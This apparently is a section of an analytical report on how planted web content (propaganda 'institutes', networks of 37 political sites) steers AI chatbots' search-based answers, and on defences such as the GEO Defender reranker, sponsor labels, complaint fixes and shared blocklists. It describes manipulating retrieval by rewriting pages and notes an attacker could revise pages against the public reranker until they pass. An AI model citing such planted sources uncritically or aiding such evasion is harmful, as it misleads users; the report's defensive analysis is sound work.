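The perplexity filter flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 4.5% of the unaltered ones, so it was more likely to flag an unaltered page. The general warning helped most with GPT-5.5, where it cut citations of the rewritten page from 45% to 36%. But GPT-5.5 also cited far fewer of the unaltered pages, which suggests that part of the drop came from citing fewer sources in general.

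GEO Defender had little effect on the answers' average quality. GPT-5.5 compared each defended answer with one written from the ten original pages, and judged about a quarter of the defended answers better, half comparable and a quarter worse. The average change was −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. The quality of GPT-5.5's own answers fell slightly but measurably, with 26% judged worse and 15% better. Some of these differences would probably have appeared without any defence, because a model rarely writes the same answer twice.

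The share of answers citing rewritten pages fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, but some of the answers in the first figure would have cited the original versions anyway. The ordinary reranker put the rewritten page in its top five in 345 of the 616 tests, or 56%, compared with the 50% expected for a page chosen at random. GEO Defender therefore seems to do more than cancel the advantage of rewriting and to push rewritten pages well below where an ordinary page would rank.

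GEO Defender could cause serious problems for honest publishers because it reacts to how a page is written. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. They count AutoGEO as an attack, although it was designed for cooperative rewriting. If a candidate's staff used AutoGEO to make an accurate healthcare policy easier to find, the defence might suppress the policy along with the propaganda.

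The researchers did not test GEO Defender against attackers who adapt to it. It worked against the four of seven rewriting methods that were not used to build it, though less consistently against two of them, but none of those methods was designed to evade it. Since its code is public, an attacker could run the reranker privately and keep revising a page until it ranked well. The attack success rate would presumably rise above 6.2%, but nobody has measured by how much.

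The tests also left out data voids, searches with few relevant results, where planted text has its best chance. Each rewritten page competed with nine other relevant pages. If a search finds only the manufacturer's own page and two copies of it, a reranker that passes five pages to the model will pass all three, regardless of order. The written rules could still require the model to ignore them, but then it would have no pages to answer from.

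A system that finds little reliable information could tell the user so. Google once showed warning banners above some search results that might be unreliable, but Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* reported in 2024 that it had dropped them. Google said improvements to its search engine had made the banners appear less often. Researchers called for more transparency about the banners.

### Naming the sponsor in the answer

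A label is less drastic than exclusion, because users can still read and judge the text. The Hanover Institute should be easy to label. According to The Jerusalem Post, its site now describes it as government-funded, gives its agent's registration number and doesn't call it independent. An AI system could include that information whenever it cites the institute.

But a system that relied on what sites say about themselves would have been wrong earlier in August, when the institute still claimed to have no external funding. The Guardian reports that after reporters exposed the institute, it added a note saying the claim "was true when it was written". That is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 work order, which predates the institute's first reports. The Justice Department's filings are a better source, and a developer could match the web addresses in them to the pages its search tool retrieves.

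This kind of label misses sponsors who don't register. Nobody knows who runs the 37 political sites, for example. The researcher Renée DiResta told NPR that the ethical course would be to disclose the funding, or at least indicate that the sites are linked. Even without knowing the sponsor, an AI system could tell the user that the Kalamazoo Beacon belongs to a group of 37 sites set up on the same day.

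Labels can also mislead. If a system put "state-funded" beside both the BBC and the Hanover Institute, readers might conclude that the two are equally unreliable. A more useful label would state who pays, whether the funder controls the content, and whether the funder has a stake in the question.

Without a label, users have to investigate for themselves. Nick Cleveland-Stout, the Quincy Institute researcher, asked Perplexity about the foreign-agent notice at the foot of Hanover's pages. It answered that users could visit the site and judge its trustworthiness. They can, but few will open an answer's sources and read to the bottom.

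### Correcting answers after a report

Developers also change answers after someone complains, as Microsoft did with Bing's AI summaries after NPR's July test. OpenAI told NPR that its search tools cite a range of sources so that users can make their own judgements, and that it improves answers when people flag specific problems. That account comes from Pravda.ru's *Network of 37 Websites Optimized for ChatGPT to Promote Democratic Candidates*, a Russian site's summary of NPR's story, which may have simplified the company's words. (Pravda.ru is separate from the Pravda network.)

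This method can remove a harmful answer quickly, but fixing the answer to one question may not fix it when the question is worded differently. It also gives actors another way to influence chatbots. The manufacturer could flag accurate reports of forced labour as misinformation, and a developer that acted on complaints without checking them would suppress the best evidence available.

### What the companies say and what tests show

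Euronews asked the five companies whose models Demos had tested about their defences. Mistral said it continuously invests in detection and prevention, and OpenAI said it has teams dedicated to disrupting suspected covert influence operations. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company has a similar team and that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. xAI and Google had not replied by publication. The table lists these and other statements alongside test results.

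| Company | Stated policy or action | Relevant test result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disrupts covert operations and corrects flagged answers | ChatGPT cited the 37 political sites in 19 of 37 answers |
| Google | Treats manipulation of AI answers in Search as spam | Gemini and Google search cited none of those sites |
| Anthropic | Investigates influence operations and has Claude present several perspectives | Its model cited the sanctioned Russian foundation favourably in Demos' test |
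| Mistral | Invests in detection and prevention | As for Anthropic |
| xAI | Did not reply to Euronews | As for Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Says some reported attacks on Copilot's memory no longer work | Bing's AI summaries failed to debunk most of the false claims they addressed in NPR's July test |

Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because the tests covered different campaigns and Demos tested raw models instead of finished chatbots. All five models in Demos' test, including OpenAI's and Google's, cited the foundation favourably at least once.

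In their replies, no company said how many campaigns it had caught or missed. Presenting several perspectives can even help a campaign that only needs to create doubt. Google's report for the second half of 2025 under the EU's disinformation code lists Search, YouTube and advertising as the services it covers. Its summary of election work mentions helping people navigate AI-generated political content. That is a different problem from planted text, because text can be planted or honest whether a person or AI wrote it.

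OpenAI's work on influence operations mostly concerns people who use ChatGPT to produce propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping two such operations, run from Russia and Iran, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. Banning the accounts makes it harder for those groups to write text with ChatGPT. It doesn't remove pages they have already published, and they can switch to another company's model or run one on their own computers.

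### What exposure did in two cases

ChatGPT linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting when it warned The Guardian about the Hanover Institute's funding. The links suggest that ChatGPT found the coverage through search, not that OpenAI had detected the campaign. A question that doesn't name the institute is less likely to bring up that coverage. In Politico's neutral tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's material in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza*.

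According to Pravda.ru's summary, Google said it had found a policy violation on the 37 political sites and blocked the content. It is unclear from the summary whether Google acted before NPR or VisionHeight drew attention to the sites. If it did, Google caught a disguised campaign within about six weeks of its launch. If it acted afterwards, the sites may have been absent from NPR's searches only because new sites with few links to them tend to rank low.

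Exposure can stop a campaign from growing. The Hanover Institute published nothing more between the first reports about it on 14 August and The Guardian's article 12 days later. But exposure isn't always enough to keep a campaign's pages out of answers. Parscale's contract had been public since 2025, yet in July 2026 Drop Site found chatbots citing his sites without mentioning Israel's role. On 22 September, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported another website that seemed designed to influence AI systems.

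The known cases probably make the defences look better than they are, because researchers can only test for campaigns they know about. The real figures are unknown, but suppose that reporters expose one campaign in five, and that developers neutralise 90% of the exposed campaigns but only 10% of the rest. Developers would then neutralise 26% of all campaigns (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), while researchers who studied only the exposed ones would find a rate of 90%.

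Hanover left a public record because Piro had registered as a foreign agent. A company that hires an unregistered contractor to run a single plausible "institute for ethical sourcing" leaves no such record, and reporters may never take an interest in it.

A developer could run a private test to estimate how well it detects campaigns that no one has exposed. Staff could invent several fake institutes, insert their pages into the system's search results without publishing them online, and see whether a separate team or an automatic system notices. The developer could then publish the share of fake institutes caught and the number of real ones wrongly flagged.

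### Who should decide which sites to exclude

A central list of unreliable domains would save developers a lot of repeated work. A small developer can't employ people who read Russian and Chinese, study registration records and follow lobbying disclosures. With a shared list, one good investigation could protect users of every chatbot. In NPR's test, by contrast, the political sites influenced ChatGPT but not Gemini. A published list would also let outlets see that they had been excluded and object, which they can't do if a developer demotes them silently.

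Any error on a shared list would spread to every product that used it. An outlet wrongly listed as a front could disappear from chatbot answers within a day, and its readers might never learn why. A shared list also gives governments and companies a single target for pressure. China's proposed "white list" of trusted sources carries this danger.

Ratings of whole websites are also crude. A blocklist can't exclude Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar and keep its coverage of Taiwan. It could also remove Voice of America's older reporting because the outlet was reclassified as government-controlled in 2025.

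It also matters who compiles the list. A commercial rating company such as NewsGuard has experience and publishes scores, but it sells its services to the companies that would use its scores. Governments can investigate more thoroughly, but they have an interest in how AI systems describe them. EU sanctions follow a public legal procedure, and a sanctioned outlet can challenge them in court, but they are slow and cover too few outlets to be a general guide to reliability.

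If each developer decides alone, a mistake affects fewer people and a government has to press several companies instead of one. But a developer may favour its own commercial partners or avoid excluding a state where it wants to do business, and users would have trouble noticing either.

The case for sharing evidence is stronger than the case for sharing a blacklist. An independent body funded by several sources could maintain a public register of who owns a site, who pays for it, which sites it is linked to and how investigators know this. Each entry could include a date and the site's reply. Developers would choose whether to exclude, demote or label the site, and would have to publish their rules. The register would be less useful against a front that nobody has investigated, and a determined sponsor could still create a new front.

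For the Kalamazoo Beacon, such an entry could list its registration date, its 36 sister sites and its 16 stories about one candidate, and say that its owner is unknown. Those details would justify not citing it as a local news source. For the Hanover Institute, the entry could name the Israeli government as its funder. A chatbot might reasonably cite the institute when someone asks how Israel defends its conduct in Gaza, as long as it names the funder in the same sentence.
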